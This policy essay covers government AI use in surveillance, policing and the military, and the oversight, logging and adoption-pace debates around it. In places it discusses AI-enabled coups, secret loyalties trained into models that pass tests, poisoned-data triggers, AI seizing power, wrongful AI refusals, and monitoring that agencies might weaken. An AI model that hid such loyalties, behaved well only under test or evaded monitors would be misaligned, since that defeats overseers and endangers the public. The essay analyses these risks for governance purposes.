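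Counts of searches would be even less informative if analysts used a language model. The warrant proposals apply when an official searches with an American's name, number or other identifier. An analyst could instead ask a model who in the collection is planning to blockade a port. The proposals wouldn't apply to that question because it names no American, though the answer might name twenty. To be effective, a warrant rule would have to cover the model's answers as well as the analyst's questions.

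European human rights law is better suited to this problem. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights allowed the bulk interception of messages but required safeguards at every stage, including independent approval at the outset. It held that the intrusion grows as a state moves from collecting messages to selecting and examining them. It ruled against Britain partly because nobody had to approve in advance the search terms linked to a particular person. The judges were thinking of human analysts, and if a state could claim that a message goes unexamined until a person opens it, a model could read everything under the weaker safeguards for collection.

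### Immigration enforcement and protests

There is more evidence that general-purpose AI could be used against migrants and protesters than that it has been. The Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, published in January 2026, includes a Palantir tool that uses a language model to summarise and translate tips sent to Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas, though it isn't clear what kind of AI. In another case, Judge Ellis criticised a Chicago immigration agent's use of ChatGPT.

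Experts cited by The Spokesman-Review say AI can now go through hours of drone and traffic-camera footage in minutes, which would let police find a protester long after the protest ended. The article describes a capability rather than a known operation. In the documented cases, agencies have used AI to sort and write about people who had already come to their attention, or a defined group such as visa holders. None of these cases involves a model reading a whole city's messages, though an agency doing that would be unlikely to announce it.

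### The commanders in Seoul

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Special forces broke windows to get in. Their commander, Kwak Jong-geun, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he hadn't done so. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he had received a similar order and had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law.

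Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says the commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe, although the same officers had sent their soldiers to the building in the first place. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it said the Assembly could vote in time partly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that obeyed at once might have cleared the chamber before enough lawmakers were there to vote.

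Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) generalise this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI could do their work, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power without them. The paper describes three routes. A head of state could openly deploy systems loyal to him personally. Someone with access to a system's training could give it a secret loyalty that tests don't detect. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan the coup or attack computer networks.

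Replacing people with copies of one AI model could make a plot much less likely to meet any refusal. As a rough example, if a plot needs 40 units and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. If 40 copies of one model replace them and all respond the same way, the chance is 5%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, because they watch one another, but that can also help a refusal spread.

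A full military coup of this kind would need machines that can hold streets and buildings, which are much further off than machines that can do desk work. The nearer risk is that software could replace the officials who handle the paperwork for repression, including a lawyer who won't sign a baseless warrant application or an analyst who works slowly on a list of the president's critics.

### Three objections

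A coup leader who depended on machines would have new weaknesses. A power cut, a hacker or a hidden trigger planted through poisoned training data could disable every copy of a model at once, which could not happen to an army of human soldiers. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* added that the leader would have to trust the AI, with few humans left to control it, and that it might seize power for itself. These risks could deter a cautious plotter, but they offer the public little comfort, because a failed plot could leave the weapons with a person or an AI worse than the plotter.

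Another objection is that software leaves better records than people do. Forethought points out that AI systems reason in text and create logs automatically, and that other AI systems could scan these records for suspicious behaviour. Logs have already helped to expose abuse by people. In April a former officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty to using police databases and licence plate cameras to monitor his wife, a mistress and several romantic rivals. The cameras' maker says its permanent logs help to identify such misuse. But a log can restrain a police officer because he doesn't control it, so it wouldn't restrain a president whose own appointees decide who may read it.

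The objection that human forces have often obeyed is harder to answer. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese authorities imprisoned him, and his army went in without him. American law doesn't encourage refusal either. *Reforming Military Obedience* (Ellen Nohle, Opinio Juris, 2026) explains that military courts presume orders to be lawful, so a soldier who disobeys is safe only if the order was clearly unlawful. Research mentioned in its conclusion suggests that people tend to obey even when the law doesn't require them to.

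Human refusal is therefore an unreliable safeguard, but its great advantage is that a leader can't be sure in advance who will refuse. Yoon partly succeeded in getting troops to the Assembly, but he still didn't get what he wanted. A leader with a fleet of obedient machines could test them privately beforehand.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building into the software some of the ability to refuse illegal orders that is lost when AI replaces people. Under the proposal, AI agents in government would be loyal to the officials who use them, but only within the law. The paper calls an agent without that limit an "AI henchman". Such an agent would obey the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble, and the threat of prison would not deter it.

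O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful inmate by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, and the inmate loses his eyesight. He could sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the civil rights statute applies only to a "person", the forged note deceived the staff, and some states are immune from such suits. The researchers would therefore bar an agent from a job like this until someone had shown that it rigorously follows the law.

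O'Keefe and colleagues don't want an AI agent to follow every law. The core would be constitutional and criminal law, since an agent that refused to help with offences as minor as jaywalking would be useless. The harder question is who decides what the law means. If the agent relied on its own reading, it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it thousands of times. O'Keefe and colleagues lean towards having it predict how a court would rule, as American federal judges already do when they have to apply unclear state law. The agent wouldn't be allowed to base its prediction on a bribed judge, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon.

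Having an AI agent defer to existing legal interpretations works well for a question like whether police need a warrant to enter a house, which courts have answered many times, but badly for secret intelligence and military operations, because many of the rules that bind the executive never come before a court. In the US government, questions about those rules usually go to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose lawyers work for the president. An agent that deferred to those lawyers would refuse very little that the president wanted.

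If judges have the final word, one judge's eccentric ruling could change how every government AI agent in the country behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from across the United States.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) questions whether law-following AI is technically feasible. A model might obey the law in tests and break it later, which is hard to rule out when models can pick up signs that they are being tested. A secret loyalty like those Davidson and colleagues describe would be designed to pass such tests.

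### When the model is wrong

Suppose an agency gives its AI agents 100,000 instructions a day, ten of them unlawful. The agents refuse nine of those ten, but they also wrongly refuse 0.5% of the lawful ones. Officials would see about 509 refusals a day, fewer than 2% of them justified, and would soon get used to overriding them. If the agents refused only clearly unlawful acts, and this cut wrongful refusals to one in 10,000 lawful instructions, there would be about ten wrongful refusals a day and nearly half of all refusals would be justified.

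This is a strong reason to start with a short list of acts to refuse, such as detaining legislators, firing on unarmed protesters or falsifying evidence. Such a list would also bring the agents close to the standard for soldiers, who must refuse clearly unlawful orders and are expected to obey the rest. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, consider "manifestly unlawful" orders among the cases in which a military robot might refuse.

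Someone must be able to correct a machine that wrongly refuses an order. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) assumes a command chain through which the person giving an order can override the machine's objection. That is sensible for a supply robot that misunderstands a route, but in a coup it would defeat the purpose of letting machines refuse, because the person giving the unlawful order could override the refusal. For acts on the short list, the power to override should lie outside the chain of command, for instance with a judge on call. A ship's defences against incoming missiles can't wait for a judge, but few plausible orders to shoot down a missile are unlawful.

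### Civilian control

The main argument against this is that armed forces in a democracy must obey elected leaders. A machine that refuses a president's order puts a model's interpretation of the law above that of the person voters chose. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb* (2026), Trump's June memorandum on military AI calls for steerable and controllable systems, and for the rules on autonomous weapons to ensure that AI respects the chain of command. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a law requiring AI agents to reject the president's reading of a statute might intrude on his authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

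Human generals face the same conflict, and the law hasn't resolved it for them, so it would be strange to expect software to resolve it. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes the legal confusion when a senior commander defies an apparently lawful order to use force domestically in a way that may violate civil rights.

The complaint about a company's "private veto" over the armed forces is a good one if the supplier alone decides which orders its AI is trained to refuse. The objection is much weaker if Congress writes the list of refusals, because Congress, like the president, is elected, it already makes the law that soldiers must obey, and a president has no right to order a crime. There would still be a risk that the AI wrongly refuses an order in a real emergency, which is a reason to keep the list short.

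A statute would also have to address how easily an administration could change the model. A president who dismisses a general for refusing an order must find another who will obey, and the public may notice, but replacing a model that refuses with one that doesn't could take an afternoon. Congress could require outside approval before anyone changes an agent that can use force or start legal proceedings against people. Forethought suggests other limits that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as capping how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to authorise its use, and restricting where the weapons will work.

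For weapons that could be used domestically, capping the force each person commands looks more dependable than training AI to refuse wrongful orders. A cap would leave room for human disobedience, because a leader would still need many people to cooperate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* asks whether systems that control dangerous weapons can leave such room, and doubts that states should build those that can't.

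## Who can inspect uses that are secret or unrecorded?

Limits on government AI are hard to enforce if nobody outside an agency can find out how it uses the technology. Many bodies have the power to ask, but they rely mostly on records such as purchase documents, orders and signed reports. A general-purpose model can influence a decision without leaving any such record, so better record-keeping would often help more than new powers of inspection.

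### The bodies that can look inside

| Body | What it can demand | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Committees of Congress | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Claims of executive privilege, and slow courts |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records | Dismissal by the president; the defence secretary can halt some sensitive inquiries |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor | Agency records, if necessary by suing | It can't sue over some foreign intelligence records |
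| New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence | Security records and sworn evidence from two agencies | It can only recommend changes |
| City councils | Answers at budget time; in some US cities, a vote before police buy surveillance tools | Free or bundled software may need no vote |
| Civilian police boards | Anything from closed complaint files to subpoenaed records | Many act only on a complaint |
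| Police inspectorate for England and Wales | Information and access to premises | It can't order a force to change |
| Courts | Evidence relevant to a case | Somebody has to bring one, and the government can claim state secrets |
| Public-records requesters | Records that already exist | Exemptions for security and investigations |

Congress has the strongest formal powers in the United States, but it can take years to enforce them. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021. An AI supplier might replace its model several times in that period. The majority party normally controls subpoenas, so Democrats gain that power in January. They have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracts, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

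Inspectors general are better placed to examine secret systems, because they work inside the agency and have cleared staff. But they depend on the government they inspect. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Department of Defense's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Police have more outside inspectors and fewer secrets than armed forces, but those inspectors usually need a lead. Seattle's watchdog learned of a sergeant's use of ChatGPT from a complaint. Journalists could request the settings for Draft One, including the disclosures that some departments had switched off, because they knew which product to ask about.

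### How a prompt escapes inspection

A public list of AI systems can provide that lead. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the US government's inventory had more than 3,600 active or planned uses last year, 70% more than the year before. One entry is a system that the Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing to assess new inmates' potential for misconduct, and a prisoner's lawyer who reads that entry knows to ask about the system.

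The inventory is much less useful for the armed forces, because the rules let the Department of Defense leave out its individual uses and they exempt the intelligence agencies. The department's portal, GenAI.mil, can have more than 2 million users in a week without the public list showing what any of them do. The civilian entries are also unreliable. In 2023 the GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined.

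Even a complete inventory would be a poor record of general-purpose AI, because it is organised by "use case". An agency might list a chatbot once, as an office assistant, although staff use it to edit letters, rank informants and summarise evidence. These uses can also change daily, so an annual inventory could soon be out of date.

Police purchases of single-purpose tools usually leave a contract, a budget line and perhaps a council vote before anyone uses the tool. When a detective asks an existing chatbot to name the likeliest suspect, the only record created is the prompt. City laws that require a vote on surveillance tools may not cover this use, since a chatbot that the city bought for office work isn't obviously a surveillance tool.

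The supplier may have no record of an agency's prompts. Forethought notes that government contracts often require "zero data retention", which means the supplier doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, and it doesn't stop the agency from keeping its own copy. But if it doesn't keep one, a subpoena to the supplier won't recover the exchange.

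A finished document may not show that AI was involved. In *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation*, Horsley (2024), New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence, warned that no rule required agencies to identify analysis derived from AI. He added that an agency using a foreign partner's tool might know little about how it works. A New Zealand analyst could rely on a partner's assessment without knowing that a model wrote half of it, and the inspector reviewing the analyst's work might not know either.

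### AI-written reports to Congress

Congress learns much of what it knows about the Pentagon from reports it requires by law. There were about 500 of these in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures that Rogelberg cites. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, has described loading the relevant papers into an AI model and having it draft such a report. He said this took five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time.

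Another official, Jacob Glassman, told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report to Congress. He said the team came back about a week later and called the report their best in five years. He didn't name the report, and the praise came from the people who produced it, so this is weak evidence of quality.

Saving the time isn't improper, and Congress may get some reports sooner. But the draft could omit a paper about a failed test without anyone noticing, since five hours isn't enough to check it against 50 long papers. Officials could always leave out bad news, but when a person wrote the report, a committee could ask that person why. Congress could ask for each report to name the model, list the documents that staff gave it and identify the person who checked the result.

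### The order on contractors

Congress can also question the companies that supply the models. They hold records that the Pentagon may not volunteer, such as test results, full contracts and lists of requests the models are trained to refuse. OpenAI, for example, has published only extracts from its defence agreement. On November 20, 2026, Trump signed an order that will make such questions harder to pursue.

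The White House's Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026), requires all federal contractors and subcontractors to tell the White House and their contracting agency immediately about requests from Congress. The requirement covers any "pending or future congressional request" concerning their "communications or work with the executive branch", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026).

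Companies must also "abide by any instructions" to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. Executive privilege is the president's power to keep certain communications confidential. If a company doesn't comply, agencies must consider penalties, including cancelling its contracts and barring it from new ones.

Press estimates of how many companies the order affects range from tens of thousands to about 100,000, according to Banner and Backbone. The order doesn't define a congressional request, and National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* points out that it isn't limited to subpoenas. An email from one member's office might count. MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* reports that lawyers are unsure whether GAO requests count. The executive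 branch has no deadline to finish its review, so a company could wait for months.

The order's justification is that agencies will be "chilled from sharing sensitive information with contractors" if Congress can obtain that information from the contractors. This concern is reasonable for a company that runs a model on a classified network, but congressional committees already have cleared staff and secure rooms for such material. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order is "clearly unconstitutional" (*Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*).

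A committee can still subpoena a contractor, and a company that wilfully refuses risks prosecution for contempt. The order will probably have more effect on informal questions, because a supplier that depends on Pentagon contracts has little reason to answer them without permission. It is too early to judge how agencies will apply the order. Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) explains that it took effect immediately but relies on agencies to impose the duties on contractors, and the guidance for agencies has no due date.

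Four days earlier, the White House counsel had told agencies to get White House approval before their employees agree to testify. The White House may now be involved whether Congress approaches the agency or the supplier.

### Whistleblowers

Individual employees still have some protection. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) explains that an executive order can't override whistleblowing laws. An employee of a defence contractor may report to a member of Congress what they reasonably believe is a breach of law related to the contract, gross waste or a specific danger to public safety. If the employer retaliates, the employee can seek reinstatement and back pay. Tillipman notes that these laws don't protect the company from losing its contracts.

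The main federal whistleblower protections exclude the intelligence agencies, where uses of AI are hardest to see. Staff there depend on separate rules that leave enforcement largely to the executive branch. Forethought proposes reforms, mainly to let national security whistleblowers talk to Congress. This could expose uses that no inventory or log contains, but only if somebody saw them. If one analyst with a model does the work of twenty, fewer people will be in a position to notice and report a problem.

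### Logs, flags and incident registers

Forethought also wants agencies to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and treat them as federal records. Agencies can generally destroy federal records only under schedules approved by the National Archives, and the public can request the records, subject to exemptions for secrets. The schedules would need to be strict, because agencies may already delete records of passing value once they no longer need them, and an official could easily put a prompt in that category.

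No inspector could read everything in these logs. If GenAI.mil's 2 million weekly users each made ten requests a week, reading all 20 million at one minute each would take more than 8,000 full-time inspectors. A random sample would be quick to read but poor at finding rare abuse. If one request in 10,000 were improper, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including an improper request.

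Forethought suggests software that flags suspicious AI behaviour and reports it to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. If the software flagged one in 10,000 of 20 million weekly requests, inspectors would have 2,000 to examine each week. At half an hour each, that would occupy 25 people full time. The software would miss some abuses, especially by officials who knew what triggered it, so inspectors would also need to check a random sample of requests. The outside body should also control the software's settings, since an agency could otherwise change them so that it flagged less.

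Congress is considering narrower measures. The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. According to MeriTalk, the bill would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Department of Defense, from development to operation. The Senate committee's record-keeping rule is narrower, since it concerns how autonomous weapons select targets.

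An incident register would help units learn from one another's failures. If a model in one command kept dropping dates from intelligence reports, another command could check for the same fault before relying on the model. But a register contains only what somebody noticed and reported. If a model leaves out a caveat, people might not notice until after a strike, if they notice at all. The House programme would also belong to the department, so its value to outsiders would depend on who else could read its records.

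### A log for strike summaries

A useful log for a model that summarises intelligence before air strikes would need to cover the people involved as well as the software. In the earlier example, the model summarised twelve reports about a house and left out a warning that the informant hadn't seen it for three weeks. The log of that request should hold:

- the analyst's identity, the time and the target file that the summary was for;
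- the full prompt, including any standing instructions from the unit;
- the exact model version and its settings;
- a reference to each of the twelve reports, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes;
- the model's complete answer and the analyst's edits;
- which reports the analyst opened, and for how long;
- who approved the summary, and what the commander decided.

An investigator could then establish that the warning was in the files, that the model omitted it and that the analyst never opened the report. The log would show what each person saw and could have checked, but not why the model left the warning out.

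The analyst's unit should be able to read its own entries but not alter them. Military lawyers and investigators would need the relevant entries after any strike that may have killed civilians. The inspector general should have permanent access to the whole log, so that he or she can start an inquiry without alerting the unit. Cleared staff on the armed services and intelligence committees could see totals and flagged entries, with the right to demand the rest. The public could get yearly figures on how many summaries the model produced, how many the analysts corrected and how many investigations found a serious omission.

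Storing the requests would cost very little. Even if each request included 600 documents of 5,000 characters, 1,000 requests a day would produce about 1.1 terabytes of text a year, which fits on one ordinary disk.

### Secrets, skills and clearances

The security risk is a much larger drawback of logging. An enemy who obtained a log of analysts' questions would learn whom the force is watching and what it doesn't know. Large collections of sensitive records attract thieves. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check data on 21.5 million people. A force can reduce the risk by keeping the log on the same classified network as the model, storing references to reports instead of extra copies, and recording everyone who opens an entry. It can't eliminate the risk, because inspectors could leak or lose what they read.

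Logging may also discourage candid questions or push staff towards chatbots on their own phones. It would therefore be sensible to keep full logs for uses that affect force, surveillance or arrests, and much thinner ones for travel forms. But a routine summary can later end up in a target file, so an agency could keep every exchange for perhaps 90 days, and longer if anyone uses the result in a serious decision.

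Finding people to read the logs may be harder than creating the logs. Horsley reports that a working group of intelligence watchdogs from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) was concerned that training in AI oversight was scarce, and that skilled candidates often expected higher pay or couldn't get a security clearance. The group was also concerned that inspectors lacked a clear standard for judging intelligence agencies where AI rules exempt them.

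A review in Australia suggests these problems are manageable. In May 2024 the country's intelligence inspector published a summary of a review of AI use at the six agencies it oversees. It raised no concerns about legality or human rights, but urged the agencies to keep making their AI systems easier to audit. At the time, the agencies mainly used AI to help human analysts and did not let it act or decide on its own. Inspecting AI agents that carry out thousands of steps would require more technical skill.

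Forethought wants the US Government Accountability Office to have more capacity to audit national security uses of AI. Police oversight needs something similar, because a civilian board in a small city can't employ its own machine-learning specialist. A state auditor or national inspectorate could employ a few and lend them to local boards, but they could only examine uses for which the police had kept records.

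## Should adoption be paused, staged or sped up?

Logs and audits cover only systems that an agency already uses, and people disagree about whether agencies should be using them yet. Relins and Birks want police to stop until there is evidence for each use. Several American policing and criminal justice bodies would let forces adopt the tools in steps, with checks in between. The Pentagon's leaders think delay is the bigger danger.

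### A pause, and what would end it

Relins and Birks make four recommendations, each of which depends on the ones before it. Governance documents should specify which of their rules apply to narrow AI and which to general-purpose AI. A force should choose a narrow tool if one could do the job and the force has the data and skills to build it. If it can't, it should record why. Police should not use general-purpose AI operationally until researchers have methods for evaluating it on particular police tasks and findings from those evaluations. An independent body should produce that evidence and decide when it is sufficient.

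The pause would therefore end one use at a time, when the body was satisfied with the evidence for that use. Relins and Birks want the body to be independent of government as well as of suppliers and police, because ministers have promised savings from AI. It would also have to publish its methods and reasoning so that outsiders could check them.

Relins and Birks expect police to adopt general-purpose AI and don't oppose it outright, but they object to forces committing to tools before testing them. They argue that once a force has paid for a tool, come to depend on it and promised savings, it will find the tool hard to give up, whatever later tests show. That is plausible, though Anchorage police did drop Draft One after three months. A short trial with little money committed seems to leave a force freer to stop using a tool.

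### Could a pause produce the evidence?

Taken literally, Relins and Birks's proposal would prevent a force from ever starting deployment. They write that each deployment must "generate its own evidence, under operational conditions", because findings from one setting carry over poorly to the next, but they also want operational deployment to wait until the evidence exists.

During a pause, researchers could still use closed cases to measure what a model invents or leaves out, and whether changing a suspect's name changes its summary. But they would need to study live use to learn whether officers read drafts less carefully after six months, or whether a tool saves time on a busy shift. The preregistered Manchester trial by Adams and colleagues depended on officers using Draft One in their ordinary work, so a strict pause would have prevented it. That trial produced some of the best evidence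 against the claim that Draft One saves time.

The obvious fix is to exempt trials that have a fixed size, an end date and the independent body's approval. Relins and Birks don't explicitly propose this, but it would fit their scheme because their body would have the power to set conditions on use.

A pause also needs someone to pay for the research, or it would continue indefinitely. The Federation of American Scientists memo points out that even the largest police departments have little reason to fund discoveries that 18,000 other agencies could use for free.

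Bans are also hard to enforce. Police1's *AI*, a guide for police commanders, argues that blanket bans don't work, because AI features arrive in routine software updates and staff use public chatbots on their own initiative. A force with a ban could therefore have widespread AI use and no record of it. This is a good reason not to rely on a ban alone, but a weak argument for buying a case-file system, since officers who paste notes into ChatGPT can be disciplined or given a safer tool for routine letters.

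In practice, institutions other than the police may have the power to impose a pause. Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025) describes a call for police to move more slowly with language models and cites the King County prosecutors' refusal to accept AI-drafted reports.

### Adoption in stages

The Federation of American Scientists proposes dividing responsibility for AI-written police reports between the federal government and local forces. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, would develop ways to score the reports, then test every product and major update and send the results to all agencies. Each force would write its own plan and adopt the software in phases. It might start with traffic incidents, where mistakes usually do less harm than in felony arrests, and with a few officers already comfortable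 with the technology. After each phase, it would assess the results and fix any problems before starting the next.

Starting with willing officers is a sensible way to find faults, but it doesn't reliably predict how other officers will use the tool. A force should repeat the assessment with randomly chosen officers before extending the tool to the whole department.

The most detailed procedure is in *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) by the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank whose AI task force includes police, judges, researchers and civil rights advocates. The procedure has five phases: define the problem and check the agency's readiness, classify the system, negotiate the contract, run a pilot, and keep monitoring. An agency that can't explain why AI would be better than the alternatives is supposed to pause at the end of the first phase.

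Classification begins with six questions about unacceptable uses, such as whether the system decides on someone's detention without real human review. If any answer is "yes", the agency can't use the system unless it can remove the problem. The agency then rates the remaining systems for risk and opportunity. A system with substantial risk and substantial opportunity is classed as "careful implementation" and needs written approval from the head of the agency. If the risk is substantial but the opportunity is low, the class is "generally avoid".

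The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026, full version with appendices) requires a pilot of at least six months for substantial-risk systems. The agency must decide beforehand how to measure success, and must compare the AI with current practice. It then formally decides whether to go ahead. If the pilot reveals constitutional violations or harms that the agency can't mitigate, it must end the contract. An agency that goes ahead reassesses the system every year, and immediately if an update changes how the system works or staff use it for something new.

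These are real exit conditions, but the procedure is circular in much the same way as the pause. A system needs support from pilots or independent research to earn a "substantial" opportunity rating. A new kind of chatbot has neither, so the first force to consider it should get "generally avoid", two phases before the pilot that might change the rating. The framework does allow an agency to proceed with a written justification, but early adopters would all have to use that exception, so the quality of the justification is very important.

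Staged adoption also leaves police chiefs to judge projects they may have championed. The framework is voluntary, and users are invited to adapt it. Relins and Birks warn of a regime that "safety-washes" decisions made for other reasons. Britain's PoliceAI centre illustrates the risk. According to the National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026), the centre is piloting AI that sorts and summarises digital evidence in up to ten forces, and plans to extend it to all 43 forces in England and Wales by 2027. It promises independent testing for accuracy and bias before deployment. But officials announced the date for national use before the pilots had finished, so a bad result would now be awkward for them.

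The National Policing Institute, an American research group, thinks most forces aren't ready for a procedure like the Council's. At its April 2026 roundtable of people from 13 agencies, 83% said their agency had formally deployed an AI tool, and 44% said it had trained nobody to use AI. (These percentages probably count people, since they fit 18 respondents better than 13 agencies.) The institute would first train the staff who buy software, then commanders, then supervisors, with front-line training throughout. It advises forces to find out what AI they already have, check their data, and begin with low-risk internal uses. It doesn't name any result that should make a force abandon a tool.

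Microsoft hosted and helped to fund the roundtable, and it also supports the Council's task force. That is a reason to have someone without a commercial interest decide when a pilot has failed. It doesn't make either group's advice wrong, and the Council's contract terms are demanding for suppliers.

The small size of most agencies is a bigger practical problem. About three quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For a substantial-risk system, the Council recommends an assessment team with a lawyer, a sector specialist, community representatives and, if the system is complex, a technical expert. A 20-officer department can't assemble such a team for every purchase. The Council leaves open whether states or regions should provide shared reviewers. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* examines how Congress,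 the states and private organisations could turn the task force's advice into lasting institutions.

### Do low-stakes uses stay low-stakes?

Starting with low-risk uses only works if someone can identify them. Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can, because the stakes depend on how people use a model's output. For example, sorting incoming crime reports looks like clerical work, but if the software consistently ranks one type of crime last, victims of that crime wait longer for help. They suggest treating all of policing as high-stakes, which would avoid repeated arguments over where to set the threshold.

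The staged proposals disagree about which uses are low-risk enough to start with. The National Policing Institute lists "documentation support" among the safer places to start. Under the Council's questions, a tool probably poses a substantial risk if it influences charging or processes sensitive personal data, which would cover most software that drafts or summarises police reports. The Federation of American Scientists would start with traffic reports, but these aren't reliably minor. A routine stop can turn into a drugs case, and a driver injured in a crash can die a week later.

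Suppose a force produces 20,000 AI summaries a year and 1% of them later influence an arrest or a child-protection decision. Nobody could have identified those 200 summaries when the model wrote them, and reviewing all 20,000 to a high standard would remove most of the benefit. The Council requires a new assessment when staff put a system to a new use, but a supervisor who opens an old summary is unlikely to see that as one.

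Attaching the strict rule to the decision would be more practical. An officer who applies for a warrant, or a supervisor who closes a safeguarding referral, would have to read and cite the original documents, whatever summaries they had seen. The force could then allow summaries quite widely. This wouldn't solve the sorting problem, because nobody makes a visible decision about a report that stays at the bottom of the queue. The force would also need to check a random sample of the reports that the software ranked low.

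The Council's advice to compare the AI with current practice is better than treating everything in policing as high-stakes, which would put a shift rota under the same rules as an arrest. If clerks misfile 5% of reports, software that misfiles 2% reduces the risk, even in a dangerous area of work, provided its mistakes don't all fall on the same victims.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Department of War (2026) took the opposite view in an AI strategy memorandum that Hegseth signed on January 9. He wrote that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and "therefore speed wins". He considered moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", which presumably means models that don't reliably do what their users intend.

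The memorandum turns this into deadlines. Staff must be able to use the latest models within 30 days of public release, and suppliers' ability to deliver them becomes a primary criterion for buying. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. That wording might let the board waive parts of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, though the memorandum doesn't mention it. Hegseth also wanted to eliminate "blockers" in a list of areas that includes testing and certification. He seems to have counted testing itself as a blocker, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though he could have meant obstacles to getting tests done.

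Seven projects lead the effort, ranging from GenAI.mil and agents for office work to Agent Network, which covers battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The same preference for speed therefore applies both to office work, such as travel claims, and to air strikes.

The department will base future funding mainly on how much people use each system and on its effect on the mission. Usage is easy to count but is a poor measure of quality. Users can also be wrong about whether a tool helps them, as the Manchester trial showed. A popular tool could score very well on usage even if it drops caveats from intelligence reports.

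### Where is the race?

The argument from competition is that rivals will adopt AI whatever the United States does, so if it waits for better evidence, it will face an enemy that already uses AI. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael also says the department has under-deployed AI in the past. The argument is much stronger for some kinds of work than for others.

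The argument that armed forces must adopt AI quickly to keep up with rivals has little force for paperwork, because processing travel forms faster won't decide a war. Quick adoption may still be reasonable there, since the savings are useful and most mistakes are easy to correct. A supporter of rapid adoption could reply that office use builds the data systems and habits that fighting units will need later. That is a fair point about infrastructure, but it doesn't justify skipping tests in the fighting units.

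In targeting, speed can decide who survives. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said during the Iran conflict that AI helps leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. He added that humans still decide on the use of force. But deciding faster doesn't help if the target is wrong, and a model that spent three months in testing before deployment could still help a commander decide quickly in battle. The harm from that delay depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, which the Pentagon can't know without testing.

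The memorandum's public text offers no evidence about how fast rivals are moving, though its classified annexes might. It describes the United States as having a lead, and a country with a lead has time for some testing unless the lead is very short. Senator Elissa Slotkin also accepts that there is a race, but Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026) quotes her as saying that the country must beat China and that doing so requires limits on the Pentagon's AI.

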